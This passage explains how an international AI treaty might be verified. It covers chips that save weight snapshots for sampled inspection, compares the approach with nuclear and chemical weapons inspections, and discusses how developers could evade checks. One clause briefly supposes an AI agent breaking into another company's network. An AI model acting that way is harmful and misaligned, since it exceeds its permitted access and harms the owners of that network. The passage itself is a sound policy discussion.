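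*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to make inspectors' visits more informative. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were using, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about its training runs to show which run had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run.

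Inspectors would then need to check only a sample, much as chemical weapons inspectors may choose buildings at random. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and used 1,000 of them for a secret training run. If each of those 1,000 chips kept a snapshot of the run, inspectors who examined 300 registered chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one snapshot. But they would learn nothing from the sample about chips the country had never registered.

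Critics object that software leaves weaker physical traces than bombs or chemicals. An underground nuclear test produces argon-37, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 35 days. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors must arrive within six days of a request, and about 89% of the gas would remain after six days. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspected country can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Nerve agents can leave detectable residues for much longer, but a developer could delete its logs and move a copy of the model abroad within minutes.

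Supporters can reply that large training runs still need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that satellites can see. That makes a hidden data centre easier to look for than a hidden file. But the physical evidence mainly shows how much computing takes place. It would do little to reveal a small but dangerous training run, or an agent that broke into another company's network from a known data centre. Better training methods could also reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

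Managed access would need to change as well. The chemical weapons treaty allows the inspected country to log off its computers, which barely hinders inspectors looking for residues in a pipe. In a data centre, logging off would hide what they came to examine. Under an AI treaty, the computers could instead keep running while a program approved by both sides checks something narrow, such as whether repeating a declared training run produces the declared weights. Inspectors would receive the result without seeing the weights, but both sides would have to trust the program and the hardware it ran on.
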